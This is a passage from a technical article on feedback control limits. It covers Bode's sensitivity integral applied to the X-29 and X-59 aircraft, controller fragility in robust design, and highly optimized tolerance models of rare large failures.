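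Ruth and colleagues found the same pattern in models of three missile-like airframes with controllers of similar bandwidth. The peak was 2.34 for an unstable pole at 7.3 rad/s and 2.88 for one at 12.9 rad/s. Stabilising the airframe with the faster pole left the designer very little freedom.

### NASA's second look

Jared Grauer, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, wanted to apply Stein's method to the X-59, an aircraft NASA and Lockheed Martin designed to make a quieter sonic boom. In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, he first checked the X-29 calculation against six detailed linear models of that aircraft.

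Grauer checked the theorem numerically on a model with an unstable pole at 3.05 rad/s. The integral of ln|S| matched π times the pole to every decimal place shown, with and without the sensors, filters and extra compensation. He also accepted 40 rad/s as an appropriate value for the X-29's available bandwidth, but he did not accept Stein's explanation that it came from the bending of the fuselage and the sampling rate of the flight computer. The first bending modes were at about 70 rad/s, according to NASA documents, and Grauer judged the sampling rate adequate.

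In Grauer's analysis, the limit came mainly from an actuator that began to lag at about 20 rad/s and a part of the control law that compensated for lag. Without the sensors, filters and compensation, the model's available bandwidth was about 25 rad/s. Sensors and filters reduced it to about 16, and the compensation raised it to about 40. That increase undermines Stein's claim that the hardware alone fixes the available bandwidth. Grauer says an engineer early in the project would probably have used the actuator's 20 rad/s as the available bandwidth. The formula would then have given a peak of about 3 and a guaranteed phase margin of only 19 degrees, which is too pessimistic.

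The six models also show how loose the estimate is. In one, with a pole at 5.1 rad/s, |S| peaks at 2.7, whereas Stein's values for W1 and Wa would predict about 1.6, because the formula assumes an ideal shape that the real controller did not achieve. Another model has a phase margin of 45 degrees despite a peak of 1.8. The margin computed from the peak is only a guaranteed minimum, so the 34 degrees did not prove that the X-29 had to miss its specification.

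For the X-59, Grauer examined 203 flight conditions in the configuration that included the most unstable cases. The worst unstable pole was about 3.1 rad/s, roughly half that of the X-29. The X-59 was not much easier to control, however, because its structure began to flex at about 33 rad/s, which ruled out the simple compensation that had helped the older aircraft. Estimates based on the hardware underestimated the peaks, and fitting Stein's idealised curve to a typical case gave misleading values for the available bandwidth. But gain and phase margins calculated directly showed that the aircraft was robust enough, although it had trouble meeting the traditional specifications.

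Grauer concludes that Stein's method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design, where engineers should rely on detailed models and simulation. He criticizes the assumed shape and the choice of Wa, not the theorem itself. The formula for M is therefore best used as an early warning that an aircraft may be hard to control.

### Balancing a stick

Balancing an extendable pointer on the palm is a version of the X-29 problem. A balanced stick has an unstable pole of about √(g/l), where g is the acceleration of gravity and l is an effective length, about two thirds of the stick's real length, so shorter sticks have faster poles. Stein puts the available bandwidth of a human balancer at about 2 cycles a second and calculates that sensitivity rises sharply for sticks shorter than a foot and a half.

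Leong and Doyle instead use the delay τ between seeing and moving. Their T measures how much errors in vision disturb the stick, and its peak magnitude must be at least e^(pτ). This limit also follows from a result related to Bode's integral, which is that the average of ln|T| over frequency, weighted towards low frequencies, is at least pτ. With their typical delay of 0.3 seconds, the minimum peak is about 2.6 for a stick 1.5 metres long and about 6.7 for a stick a quarter as long.

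Where the person looks matters even more. If the person watches a low point on the stick, that point can appear still while the stick is swinging. Looking there adds a right half-plane zero at q, which multiplies the minimum peak by |(p + q)/(p − q)|. For the long stick, looking a third of the way up raises the minimum from 2.6 to about 16. The reader can test this by balancing the extended pointer while looking at its tip, then shortening it, then extending it again and looking lower down. Wearing a cap helps in the last test because the brim hides the top of the stick.

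A heavy stick, by contrast, should be about as easy to balance as a light one until the arm gets tired. Leong and Doyle say that the predictions match what people experience, and they cite earlier gaze experiments that are consistent with them. The match is qualitative, and the model describes movement in only one direction. Delay may also not be the only reason a person fails to balance a short stick.

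### Stable only near the target

Bode's integral does not account for the size of a disturbance. Stein also warned in his lecture that a controller with limited power can stabilise an unstable plant only locally, so a large enough disturbance can push the plant beyond the region where the controller can stabilise it.

The simple unstable plant with a limited actuator shows how sharp the boundary is:

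dx/dt = x + u, with |u| at most 1.

As before, the plant cannot recover once |x| exceeds 1. From x = 0.99, the actuator's full push brings the deviation back to zero in 4.6 seconds, but from x = 1.01 the deviation grows to 2 in the same time despite the same push. No controller can do better, whether it is linear, nonlinear or learned from data, because none can push harder than the actuator allows. Delay shrinks the safe region, so a controller that starts to respond half a second late can recover only from deviations that began below about 0.61.

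Limits on actuator speed have a similar effect. In Stein's simulation of an X-29 controller, small commands produced well-behaved responses with about 100 percent overshoot. Once the commands were large enough for the control surfaces to reach their maximum rate, slightly larger ones made the aircraft diverge.

The Saab Gripen, a fighter that diverges about half as fast as the X-29, crashed while landing on an early test flight in February 1989. Investigators attributed the crash to unstable oscillations in which the actuators reached their limits. Saab redesigned the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed for similar reasons in August 1993, after which a second redesign succeeded.

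Stein also interprets the 1986 Chernobyl accident as a control failure, and says that this simplified interpretation is his own. At low power the reactor was unstable, because more steam in its tubes strengthened the reaction, which produced more steam. Operating rules prohibited sustained running at low power, but the hardware did not enforce them. On the night of the accident, operators ran the reactor below the permitted power with most of its control rods withdrawn, and disabled circuits that would have shut it down automatically. When the power began to rise, the available rods moved in at their maximum rate, which was too slow. Stein counts the operators and their rules as part of the control system, so in his view the system itself had moved the reactor to a state from which it could not recover.

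Both cases illustrate the danger of limited actuators. Neither is a test of Bode's integral, which assumes that the actuators never reach their limits.

### Controllers outside the premises

The theorem covers only linear controllers that don't change over time, so a nonlinear or time-varying controller might avoid its tradeoff. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Continuous-Time Control and Filtering Limitations* (2022) explains that the classical proofs use complex analysis, which hardly carries over to nonlinear or time-varying systems.

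One candidate is reset control, in which the controller returns some of its internal variables to a fixed value whenever a stated condition occurs. In *Beyond the Waterbed Effect*, Chen, Saikumar and colleagues (2018) tested such a controller on a stage that positions objects to within nanometres. It followed commands better and reduced noise more than a linear design with a similar phase margin. The drawback is that resetting creates signals at multiples of the original frequency, which a linear controller would not produce (*Band-Passing Nonlinearity in Reset Elements*, 2020).

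Muramatsu (2025), in *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer*, analysed a controller that uses time delays to cancel disturbances that nearly repeat, such as those in rotating machinery. Its integral is negative, so suppression outweighs amplification. This agrees with the general formula for loops whose gain falls only as fast as 1/ω, like the first example above, although Muramatsu presents it as avoiding the tradeoff. To avoid amplifying disturbances at any frequency, the controller must also keep the phase of L within 90 degrees of zero, and with poorly chosen settings it still amplifies them at some frequencies. Stein's objection seems to apply too, because real hardware rarely allows such precise control of phase far beyond its working range.

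Other limits hold even when the controller is nonlinear. In *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Fang and Zhu (2020) consider a linear plant with any stabilising controller that uses only past and present measurements, including one trained by machine learning. They prove that the total signal entering the plant has a minimum size. This minimum depends on how unpredictable the disturbance is, and it doubles if the plant has an unstable mode that doubles at each time step. Unstable plants are therefore inherently harder to control, but the bound limits the size of a signal and, unlike Bode's integral, does not describe a trade-off between frequencies.

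Bode's theorem is much narrower than Csete and Doyle's phrase "conservation of fragility" can suggest. It constrains the integral of ln|S| over frequency for a single loop. It does not quantify a trade-off between, say, tolerance to sensor noise and tolerance to a broken actuator, and it does not imply that every gain in robustness creates an equal fragility somewhere else. Amplification also does little harm at frequencies where disturbances are rare, as the engineers of SORCE found. The theorem does not fix the height of the peak in |S| either. Doubling the X-29's available bandwidth would lower Stein's estimate of the peak from 1.73 to 1.31 while leaving the integral unchanged. Faster actuators might be heavier or less reliable, but that would not follow from Bode's theorem.

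## Are optimal robust controllers themselves fragile?

The guarantees of robust control usually assume that the controller is implemented exactly as designed. *Robust, Fragile, or Optimal?* (Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1997) challenged that assumption with examples showing that the H2, H-infinity, l1 and μ methods can all produce controllers that become unstable after vanishingly small changes in their own coefficients. H2 design generalises the averaging criterion of LQG, and l1 design limits the largest error that a bounded disturbance can cause. The coefficients are the numbers in the controller's transfer function, such as 12, 12, 1 and −7 in (12s + 12)/(s − 7).

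### Errors in the controller and errors in the plant

The controller can be uncertain too, even though the designer chooses it and has to measure only the plant. Alfaro and Vilanova (2012), in *Fragility-Rings*, give several reasons. Analogue components have tolerances, digital controllers round their numbers, and engineers adjust the settings once the loop is running, sometimes by 10 or 20 percent. They consider these adjustments the most likely cause of large departures from the design.

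In this debate, "fragility" has a narrower meaning than elsewhere, namely sensitivity to changes in the controller while the plant stays fixed. "Robustness" means tolerance of changes in the plant while the controller stays fixed. *Balancing a Stick with Eyes Shut* (2023) tests controllers with 1,000 small random changes to the plant and another 1,000 to the controller, and finds them fairly robust and not fragile.

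Controller errors and plant errors overlap. In a single loop, stability depends on L, the product of plant and controller, so a controller gain that is 10 percent too low has the same effect on stability as an actuator that is 10 percent too weak. An uncertainty set that covers one of these errors also covers the other.

A small change in a coefficient can cause a much larger change in how the loop behaves. Suppose a design places all six closed-loop poles at −a, so that they are the roots of (s + a)⁶ = 0. If a rounding error changes the right-hand side to one millionth, each pole moves by 0.1, because 0.1⁶ is one millionth. *Maximizing the Closed Loop Asymptotic Decay Rate for the Two-Mass-Spring Control Problem* describes a real example. The controller that makes vibrations die away fastest puts all six poles at −0.7746. Rounding its coefficients to five significant digits scatters the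 poles and leaves the slowest pair at about −0.66. The loop remains stable but loses about 15 percent of the decay rate that the design maximised.

### A loop with too little room below

The most notorious example in the 1997 paper comes from the textbook by Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum. Moreira and Basilio (2007), in *Fragility problem revisited*, give its details. The plant is

P = (s − 1)/((s − 2)(s + 1))

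and is hard to control because it has an unstable pole at 2 and a right half-plane zero at 1. The design goal was a large upper gain margin, meaning that the loop should stay stable even if its gain turned out to be much higher than intended. The resulting controller has 14 coefficients and tolerates a gain 3.5 times the intended one.

But its lower gain margin is 0.9992 and its phase margin is 0.17 degrees, so losing about 0.08 percent of its gain makes the loop unstable. Even with no error, |S| exceeds 1,000 at one frequency, so feedback amplifies disturbances there more than a thousandfold.

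An idealised controller with one adjustable number shows how this can happen. Let K = −c(s + 1), and let m be the ratio of the actual gain to the intended gain. The factor s + 1 cancels the plant's stable pole, and the remaining closed-loop pole is at

s = −(2 − mc)/(mc − 1).

The loop is stable only when mc lies between 1 and 2, so the upper gain margin is 2/c and the lower one is 1/c. A designer who maximises only the upper margin will reduce c towards 1, where the slightest loss of gain makes the loop unstable. The 1997 controller is more elaborate, which allows its upper margin to exceed 2, but its lower margin is poor for the same reason.

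### The replies

The control theorist Pertti Mäkilä replied the following year in *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998), which also includes Keel and Bhattacharyya's rejoinder. He argued that the examples were poor, and that the problem was already well known and easy to fix by changing either the optimization criterion or the way the controller was implemented. Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed on every point.

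The best-known example did contain a mistake. Moreira and Basilio credit Mäkilä's *Fragility and robustness puzzles* (1999) with showing that an inaccurate intermediate result had led to the wrong controller. The correct controller is simpler but still fragile. Its lower gain margin is only 0.9965, and it tolerates changes of 0.14 percent in its coefficients, compared with 0.038 percent for the miscalculated one.

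Changing the criterion did. Moreira and Basilio instead minimised the peak of |S|, which is also an H-infinity problem. For the idealised controller, |S| is 2/(2 − c) at zero frequency and 1/(c − 1) at very high frequencies. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at c = 4/3, where both are 3. No linear controller can achieve a lower peak for this plant. The gain margins are then 0.75 and 1.5, and Moreira and Basilio's practical version of this controller almost matches them:

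K = (4027s + 4037.5)/(s − 3023)

The controller gives a phase margin of 19 degrees, and its coefficients can change by up to 14.2 percent before the loop can become unstable. The 14.2 percent limit follows from the lower gain margin, because lowering every numerator coefficient and raising every denominator coefficient by that percentage reduces the gain to 0.858/1.142, or about 75 percent of its intended value.

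| Controller for the same plant | Gain range with a stable loop | Coefficient change tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Large upper gain margin, as published in 1997 | 0.9992 to 3.5 | 0.038% |
| Large upper gain margin, corrected | 0.9965 to 3.5 | 0.14% |
| Arbitrary first-order controller | 0.79 to 1.25 | 11.2% |
| Smallest peak of \|S\| | 0.75 to 1.50 | 14.2% |

Keel and Bhattacharyya included the arbitrary controller to show that a design not meant to be optimal could be far less fragile than an optimal one. Moreira and Basilio answer that this controller has worse margins than the one with the smallest peak of |S|. It is also fairly close to optimal for another H-infinity problem, tolerating the largest possible additive error in the plant. It scores 15 on that problem, and the best possible score is 12.

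### Measuring fragility

The most extreme figure in the dispute is for the μ-synthesis controller of a magnetic suspension system, which holds an object up with an electromagnet. By Keel and Bhattacharyya's measure, the controller tolerates a change of only about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ percent in its coefficients. Moreira and Basilio calculate that it tolerates 6.58 percent.

Keel and Bhattacharyya treat the controller's coefficients as a vector. Their measure is the length of the shortest change to that vector that makes the loop unstable, divided by the length of the vector itself. The coefficients of this controller range from 1 to about 8 × 10¹⁷, and the shortest destabilising change has a length of about 1,179, so the ratio is tiny. But nearly all of that change falls on one coefficient, whose value is 1,468, so an engineer would have to get that coefficient wrong by 80 percent to make the loop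 unstable in this way.

Moreira and Basilio instead allow every coefficient to change by up to the same percentage of its own value, and look for the smallest percentage that can destabilise the loop. This measure suits component tolerances and adjustments made in percentages. It also doesn't depend on the choice of units. Expressing time in milliseconds instead of seconds multiplies the coefficients by different powers of a thousand, which changes the relative lengths of the vectors but not the percentages.

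The older measure correctly guarantees that no coefficient change of length less than 1,179 can destabilise the loop. It would suit a computer that stored every coefficient with the same absolute rounding error. Such a computer would need about 50 binary digits for this controller. It is a mistake to read the result as the percentage change each coefficient can tolerate.

Marques (1999), in *The robustness of H-infinity control*, tested the older measure on a real robot arm. An H-infinity controller for the arm counted as fragile by this measure, but only its leading coefficients were sensitive, and they would have had to change by far more than 1,000 percent to cause trouble. The controller worked when Marques implemented it digitally, even with heavily altered coefficients. This is only one machine, but it shows that a controller with a tiny value of the measure can still work in practice.

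Fragility may also become more common as a controller's number of coefficients grows, as Abdallah and Perez-Gonzalez argue in *On the Fragility of High-Dimensional Controllers*, a short paper submitted to a 1998 conference. A ball of fixed radius fills a vanishing share of the space around it as the number of dimensions grows. If the ball contains the coefficients that keep the loop stable, a grid of rounded values becomes less likely to have a point inside it. The geometry is correct, but the magnetic suspension example shows that a ball can badly misrepresent the true set of stable coefficients.

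### What the criterion left out

The critics showed that H-infinity methods need not produce fragile controllers, but Keel and Bhattacharyya had claimed in their abstract only that these methods can. Afolabi (2003), in *Optimal controllers are fragile*, went further and argued that constrained optimization makes optimal controllers intrinsically unstable in structure. If that means tiny coefficient changes always destabilise the loop, the controller that minimises the peak of |S| is a counterexample.

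But the critics' own explanation supports a more limited version of the warning. Moreira and Basilio blame the fragility on a bad criterion and badly chosen weights. He, Rao and colleagues (2011), in *Fragility and robustness of the control system*, also blame the design criteria, and point out that stability margins play no part in the H-infinity design process. If the criterion doesn't include the lower gain margin, a design can lose almost all of that margin without changing its score. The optimization then solves the stated problem correctly, and the designer discovers the loss only by checking something other than the criterion.

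The same thing happens with other criteria. Viaro (2010), in *Essays on Stability Analysis and Model Reduction*, notes that maximising the phase margin usually leaves a very small gain margin. In one very difficult example, the phase margin can't exceed 1.47 degrees, and a balanced controller achieves 0.74. Viaro raises the phase margin to 1.45 degrees by slightly adjusting a controller whose gain margin is exactly zero. Viaro prefers to judge a loop by the peak of |S|, which sets a lower bound on both margins.

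Poorly chosen weights can also make a controller fragile. In another of the 1997 examples, the design minimised the peak of |WT| with W = (s + 0.1)/(s + 1). Moreira and Basilio prove that, in simple problems of this type, a zero of the weight becomes a closed-loop pole, so this weight produced a slow pole at −0.1. Replacing 0.1 with 0.2 in the weight raised the tolerated change in the coefficients from 4.3 to 7.7 percent.

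Part of the loss in the main example was unavoidable. No linear controller with constant coefficients can stabilise that plant over a range of gains whose maximum is four times its minimum, so one with an upper margin of 3.5 can tolerate a drop in gain of at most 12.5 percent. The corrected controller tolerates a drop of only 0.35 percent. The criterion accounts for the gap between those two figures.

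A better gain margin alone would not have been enough either. Multiplying the corrected controller by 1.87 would let the loop tolerate gains from 53 to 187 percent of the intended value, a wider range than the controller with the smallest peak of |S| allows. But some combination of 3 percent changes in its coefficients would still make the loop unstable, so Keel and Bhattacharyya were right that coefficients need a separate check. *On stability, robustness and fragility* (Mäkilä, 2001) also found that specifications on S and T alone are not generally enough to protect against perturbations of the plant and the controller.

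None of these papers shows how common fragile controllers are in practice. Keel and Bhattacharyya chose their examples to illustrate fragility, and much of the later debate was about the same examples.

### Non-fragile design

Engineers can reduce some fragility without changing what the controller does. They can implement the same transfer function in companion form, which is one large calculation that uses the polynomial coefficients directly, or as a series of small blocks. With blocks, an error in one coefficient affects only the poles or zeros of its own block. In *Fragility and robustness*, Paattilammi and Mäkilä (1999) studied the headbox of a paper machine, which feeds pulp onto the moving wire. They advise against the companion form even for controllers designed with a good H-infinity method.

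Another remedy is to include controller errors in the uncertainty set. Keel and Bhattacharyya suggested this in 1997, along with simpler controllers of a fixed structure, and researchers have since developed both ideas. For PID controllers, the standard industrial type with three main settings, Alfaro and Vilanova measure how far the peak of |S| can rise when the settings change by up to 20 percent. They call a controller fragile if the peak can rise by more than 50 percent. Equally robust designs can differ in fragility. In Alfaro and Vilanova's examples, one tuning rule gives two plants the same peak, 1.59, but the peak can rise by 17 percent for the plant with a short delay and by 36 percent for the one with a long delay.

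Li, Shakouri and Camlibel (2025), in *Fragility Analysis of Data-Driven Feedback Gains*, extend the idea to controllers that engineers calculate directly from noisy measurements of an unknown plant. Many plants could have produced the same measurements, and the controller must stabilise all of them. Li and colleagues show that, for some controllers that do this, an arbitrarily small change in the controller would destabilise at least one of the possible plants. They give conditions for recognising such controllers and a tractable way to find the one with the largest guaranteed tolerance to such changes. A designer can avoid this kind of fragility, but Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) note in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* that some plants lack robustness under any controller.

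## Highly optimized tolerance: how optimization produces rare large failures

The fragile controllers in the Keel and Bhattacharyya dispute came largely from criteria that left something out. Carlson and Doyle's model forest shows how, in highly optimized tolerance (HOT), rare large failures happen even when the criterion includes every hazard and the designer knows all the probabilities.

### One spark in a random forest

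The forest is a square grid with 32 sites on each side, or 1,024 in all. Each site holds a tree or is bare. One spark lands at random, following a probability distribution that the designer knows. On a bare site it does nothing. On a tree it starts a fire that spreads between neighbouring trees (not diagonally) until the whole connected cluster has burned. The designer wants the highest yield, which is the average share of the land still covered by trees after the spark:

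yield = density − average share of the land burned

where density is the share of sites with trees before the spark. Extra trees raise the density, but they also connect clusters and so help fire to spread.

Suppose first that a forester plants each site at random with the same probability. At low densities the clusters are small, and a fire burns almost nothing. At a density of about 0.59, a cluster that spans the whole grid appears. Physicists call this the critical density. Above it, one giant cluster covers a share G of a very large forest. The spark hits that cluster with probability G and then burns a share G of the land, so

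yield = density − G²

At a density of 0.8 nearly every tree belongs to the giant cluster, and the yield is only about 0.16. A fully planted forest burns completely. In a very large forest, random planting does best at the critical density, where the yield is about 0.59. The spatial distribution of sparks doesn't matter, because every part of a random forest is statistically the same.

### Where to leave the gaps

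Carlson and Doyle then let the designer choose which sites to plant. In their numerical examples, the likelihood of a spark falls off in each direction like the tail of a bell curve. By their formula, more than 99 percent of sparks land in the upper left quarter of the grid, and a spark in the upper left corner is roughly 10²⁰ times as likely as one in the lower right corner.

In one design method, trees fill every site except for straight horizontal and vertical firebreaks, and a computer searches for how many firebreaks to use and where to put them. If sparks were equally likely everywhere, the best layout on a 32 by 32 grid would have two firebreaks in each direction, separating nine stands of 100 trees that cover 88 percent of the land. A spark would burn 8.6 percent of the land on average, leaving a yield of 0.79. A firebreak one site wide takes up a smaller share of a larger forest,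 so the best yield rises to about 0.94 on a 256 by 256 grid.

When the risk of sparks varies from place to place, the best layout puts firebreaks closer together where sparks are more likely. This is easy to calculate in a one-dimensional version, which Manning, Carlson and Doyle call the cuts model in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*. For example, a strip of forest might be 600 km long with a road at one end. The likelihood of a spark falls exponentially with distance from the road, and the average spark lands 1 km away. The designer has three firebreaks, so narrow that they take up no land. The arrangement with the smallest average loss divides the strip into sections of about 1, 1.9, 6.4 and 591 km, starting from the road.

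The average loss is then only 1.6 km of forest, but about one spark in 10,000 lands in the last section and burns 98 percent of the strip. Moving the last firebreak further out would shrink that rare fire, but it would increase the average loss because the more common fires in the third section would be larger.

Carlson and Doyle's other method starts with bare land and adds one tree at a time, always at the site where the expected yield is then highest. It amounts to a simple rule. Suppose an empty site lies between stands of a and b trees, which sparks hit with probabilities A and B, and a spark hits the empty site itself with probability q. Planting there gains one tree but joins the stands. The expected number of burned trees rises by

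(A + B + q)(a + b + 1) − Aa − Bb

and planting raises the yield only if this is less than 1. Between two of the 100-tree stands in the uniform example, the increase is about 20 trees, so the site should stay bare. If sparks hit each stand with a probability of only one in a million, the increase is about 0.0002 trees, so the site should have a tree. The rule therefore produces firebreaks in exposed areas and large unbroken stands in quiet ones.

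The density rises steadily, and nothing special happens as it passes the critical value. The yield keeps growing until, at a much higher density, planting another tree would no longer raise it. On the 32 by 32 grid, this method achieves yields above 0.9. The resulting forest has a cellular pattern of compact stands surrounded by well-defined barriers. At somewhat lower densities, the most exposed corner is a checkerboard of single trees.

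At each step the method compares only the layouts made by filling one bare site, a tiny fraction of all possible layouts. It also can't undo earlier choices, so it may not find the best one. But Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, ran it on larger grids and judged its results close to the true optimum.

### Four features, two fragilities

Fire sizes in these designed forests follow a power law, at least among the larger fires: the chance of a fire of size c or more is proportional to c^(−a) for some constant a. If a is 1, fires at least ten times as large are a tenth as likely. Under a bell curve, fires many times larger than usual would practically never occur. The power law appears for a broad class of spark distributions, including bell curves, that do not follow power laws. Optimization produces it by placing small stands where sparks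 are likely and large stands where they are unlikely.

Carlson and Doyle list four features of HOT states:

1. They are efficient, perform well and are robust to the uncertainties they were designed for.
2. They are hypersensitive to design flaws and to perturbations nobody anticipated.
3. Their configurations are specialised and structured, and would hardly ever arise by chance.
4. The sizes of their failures follow power laws.

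They consider the power law the least important of the four. The hypersensitivity takes two exact forms in the model.

The first concerns a flaw in the layout. If a single tree grows on a site that a firebreak should leave bare, fire spreads through it into the next stand. The damage depends on which stands the tree connects. On the 600 km strip, a breach in the last firebreak lets the fairly common fires of the third section spread into the huge fourth one, which raises the average loss from 1.6 to 35 km. In a random forest, small changes to the layout do not alter the distribution of fire sizes.

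The other concerns a change in the sparks. If a forest designed for a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, receives sparks uniformly instead, the frequency of fires increases in proportion to their size:

f(c) ~ c

Here f(c) is the frequency of fires of exactly size c. In the strip, a spark that is equally likely to land anywhere hits each section with a probability proportional to its length, so the 591 km section, which was the least likely to burn, becomes by far the most likely.

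| Firebreaks on the 600 km strip | Average loss with the expected sparks | Average loss with uniform sparks |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 1.6 km | 582 km |
| Optimized, last firebreak breached | 35 km | 594 km |
| Evenly spaced | 150 km | 150 km |

Evenly spaced firebreaks would lose 150 km under either distribution. The optimized layout does almost a hundred times better if the sparks follow the distribution the designer expected, and almost four times worse if they are uniform. Even with a breach, it does much better than even spacing under the expected sparks. Hypersensitive here means that performance drops a long way from a very high starting point, and may or may not end up worse than that of a less specialised design.

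### Power laws without a designer

When Carlson and Doyle proposed HOT, physicists already had a popular explanation for power laws, self-organized criticality, which Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld had introduced in 1987 with a sandpile model. In such a system, the internal dynamics push the density towards the critical point without anyone adjusting it. In the forest version, trees grow on random bare sites and lightning occasionally strikes at random. Fires stay small while the forest is sparse, so it fills up until large fires thin it out. Power laws arise because a system near its critical point contains clusters of all sizes.

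Physicists still study this forest model. *The Random Domino Automaton on the Bethe Lattice and Power-Law Cluster-Size Distributions* mentions properties that researchers found in related models in 2017 and 2021. It describes the forest model as oversimplified but able to reproduce some properties of real wildfires.

Both explanations lead to power laws, so a power law alone can't show which one applies. Other properties do differ:

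| | Random forest near its critical density | HOT forest |
|---|---|---|
| Density | At the critical value | Well above it |
| Shape of clusters | Irregular, fractal | Compact, with clear barriers |
| Where power laws appear | At one density | Over a range of densities |
| Effect of changing the spark distribution | None | Large |
| Effect of one misplaced tree | Negligible | Sometimes very large |

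Carlson and Doyle suggest using sensitivity as a test for HOT. If small rearrangements radically change how a system behaves, it is probably a HOT system. In their example, water flowing through a smooth, straight pipe can remain orderly up to a Reynolds number (a measure of how readily a flow becomes turbulent) of about 100,000, while in rough, twisting pipes it becomes turbulent below 1,000. The smooth pipe carries much more water at the same pressure, but slight roughness or vibration can disrupt its flow. The test is only suggestive, because a system can be sensitive for reasons unrelated to optimization.

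The two forests are also the ends of a range of designs. At one end, the designer plants trees at random and can adjust only their density, which is best set to the critical density. In *Design degrees of freedom and mechanisms for complexity*, Reynolds, Carlson and Doyle built a series of forests with more and more adjustable numbers. Each added number allowed a finer spatial pattern, closer to the cellular layout. Carlson and Doyle reported in 2000 that even a small amount of design is enough to produce HOT states in this kind of model.

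### Dividing a fixed budget among hazards

The grid is not essential to the argument. *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding* reduces it to a problem of allocating resources. There are several independent hazards, numbered by i. Hazard i occurs with probability p_i and causes a loss l_i, which becomes smaller as the designer spends more resource r_i on it. The designer minimises the average loss

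J = Σ p_i l_i, where l_i = f(r_i) and Σ r_i ≤ R

and R is the total budget. In a forest, the resource might be the density of firebreaks. *Dynamic Resource Allocation in Disaster Response* interprets it more broadly, as the effort devoted to keeping average losses small.

The losses take the form

f(r) = (c/β)(r^(−β) − 1), with β > 0

where c sets the scale and β determines how quickly spending reduces the loss. Geometry suggests its value. In a one-dimensional strip, doubling the number of firebreaks halves the length of each section, so the loss is proportional to 1/r and β is 1. In a two-dimensional forest, doubling the total length of firebreaks makes each stand half as wide and half as long. The loss falls to a quarter, so β is 2.

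At the best allocation, moving a little of the budget from one hazard to another can't reduce the average loss. The last unit of resource must therefore bring the same benefit everywhere, which means that

p_i × c × r_i^(−β−1) = λ

for every hazard, with the same constant λ. Solving for r_i and using up the whole budget gives

r_i = R × p_i^(1/(1+β)) / Σ_j p_j^(1/(1+β))

Rarer hazards get less, though not in proportion to their rarity. Putting this result into the loss function shows that, apart from a constant that matters only for small losses,

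l_i ∝ p_i^(−β/(1+β)), or equivalently p_i ∝ l_i^(−(1+1/β))

This is a power law relating each hazard's probability to the size of its loss. In a two-dimensional forest, a hazard 1,000 times rarer than another gets a tenth as much resource and causes losses 100 times as large. It adds only a tenth as much to the average loss, which is why the optimal allocation leaves the rare loss so large.

The power law depends on the assumed loss function, so if spending reduced losses along a differently shaped curve, the same optimization could produce a different relation. The power law also describes single hazards, while measured power laws usually count all events above a given size. With many hazards of closely spaced sizes, adding up the probabilities gives P(loss ≥ l) ∝ l^(−1/β). More widely spaced hazards can give a different result. For example, if each hazard is half as likely as the next smaller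 one, the probabilities of a hazard and all larger ones add up to about twice that hazard's probability, and the exponent stays at 1 + 1/β.

HOT models therefore give different exponents. For a two-dimensional forest, the allocation model gives 1/2. Newman and colleagues solved a version in which the size of the stands varies smoothly from place to place, and found 3/2. They report that Carlson and Doyle's original simulations gave about 1. Manning and colleagues traced the difference between the allocation model and the smooth version to the density of firebreaks. In the one-dimensional cuts model with exponentially distributed sparks, the exponent for small events is 2, as in the smooth version, because firebreaks are dense there and section lengths change gradually. For large events it is 1, as in the allocation model, because each section is much longer than the one before. These models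 generally produce a power law, but its exponent depends on details, which complicates comparisons with data from real fires.

### Shannon's codes as a special case

Data compression is the same allocation problem with β = 0. In the 1940s Claude Shannon worked out how to encode messages in as few binary digits as possible. Each source symbol i, such as a letter, occurs with probability p_i and gets a code word l_i digits long. The loss is the length of the code word, and the designer minimises its average.

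The limited resource is less obvious. To allow immediate decoding, no code word may be the beginning of another. If the code word for A is 0, all other code words must start with 1, so A has used up half of the available possibilities. A code word of length l uses up a share 2^(−l), and the shares can't add up to more than 1. Defining r_i as this share gives

l_i = −log₂ r_i

which is the form that the loss function approaches as β goes to zero. The allocation formula then gives r_i = p_i, so the best length is −log₂ p_i. Four symbols with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 could have the code words 0, 10, 110 and 111. The average length is 1.75 digits, compared with 2 if all the words were equally long.

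The probability of a symbol therefore falls exponentially with the length of its code word, instead of following a power law. A symbol 1,000 times rarer than another needs only about ten more digits, whereas the rarer hazard in the forest caused losses 100 times as large. In both cases, optimizing against known probabilities leaves rarer events with larger losses, but how much larger depends on how losses respond to resources.

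### When the probabilities are wrong

A case with two hazards shows what the optimum depends on. Let the loss from each be 1/r, which corresponds to β = 1 without the constant term, and let the total resource be 1. The probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. With β = 1 the resource is proportional to the square root of the probability, and the square root of 0.9 is three times that of 0.1. The optimum is therefore r = (0.75, 0.25). The losses are 1.33 and 4, and the expected loss is

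0.9 × 1.33 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.6

An equal split makes both losses 2, so its expected loss is also 2. Optimization saves 20 percent.

If the true probabilities are the other way round, the optimized design has an expected loss of

0.1 × 1.33 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.73

while the equal split still loses 2. The optimized design does have some room for error. It remains better than an equal split as long as the first hazard's true probability is above 0.75. Its expected loss also can't exceed 4, the larger of its two losses, however wrong the probabilities are. In general, as *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding* explains, the cost of such errors can be about as large as the largest event, and the danger is greatest for hazards with small estimated probabilities, because they receive few resources.

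If the designer assigns a probability of zero to a third hazard, that hazard gets no resource, so its loss is unbounded. The designer still calculates an expected loss of 1.6, so the calculation doesn't reveal the problem.

If the designer gives the third hazard a probability of one in 10,000 and reduces the others slightly to match, it receives about 0.8 percent of the resource. Its loss is then about 127, which is large but finite, and the expected loss rises only from 1.6 to about 1.63. Listing a hazard with a rough guess at its probability can thus limit the loss it causes while barely raising the expected loss, provided that somebody has thought of the hazard and knows which resources would help against it. The same paper gives new viruses and invasive species as examples of perturbations against which existing resources may be ineffective.

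### An average is not a worst case

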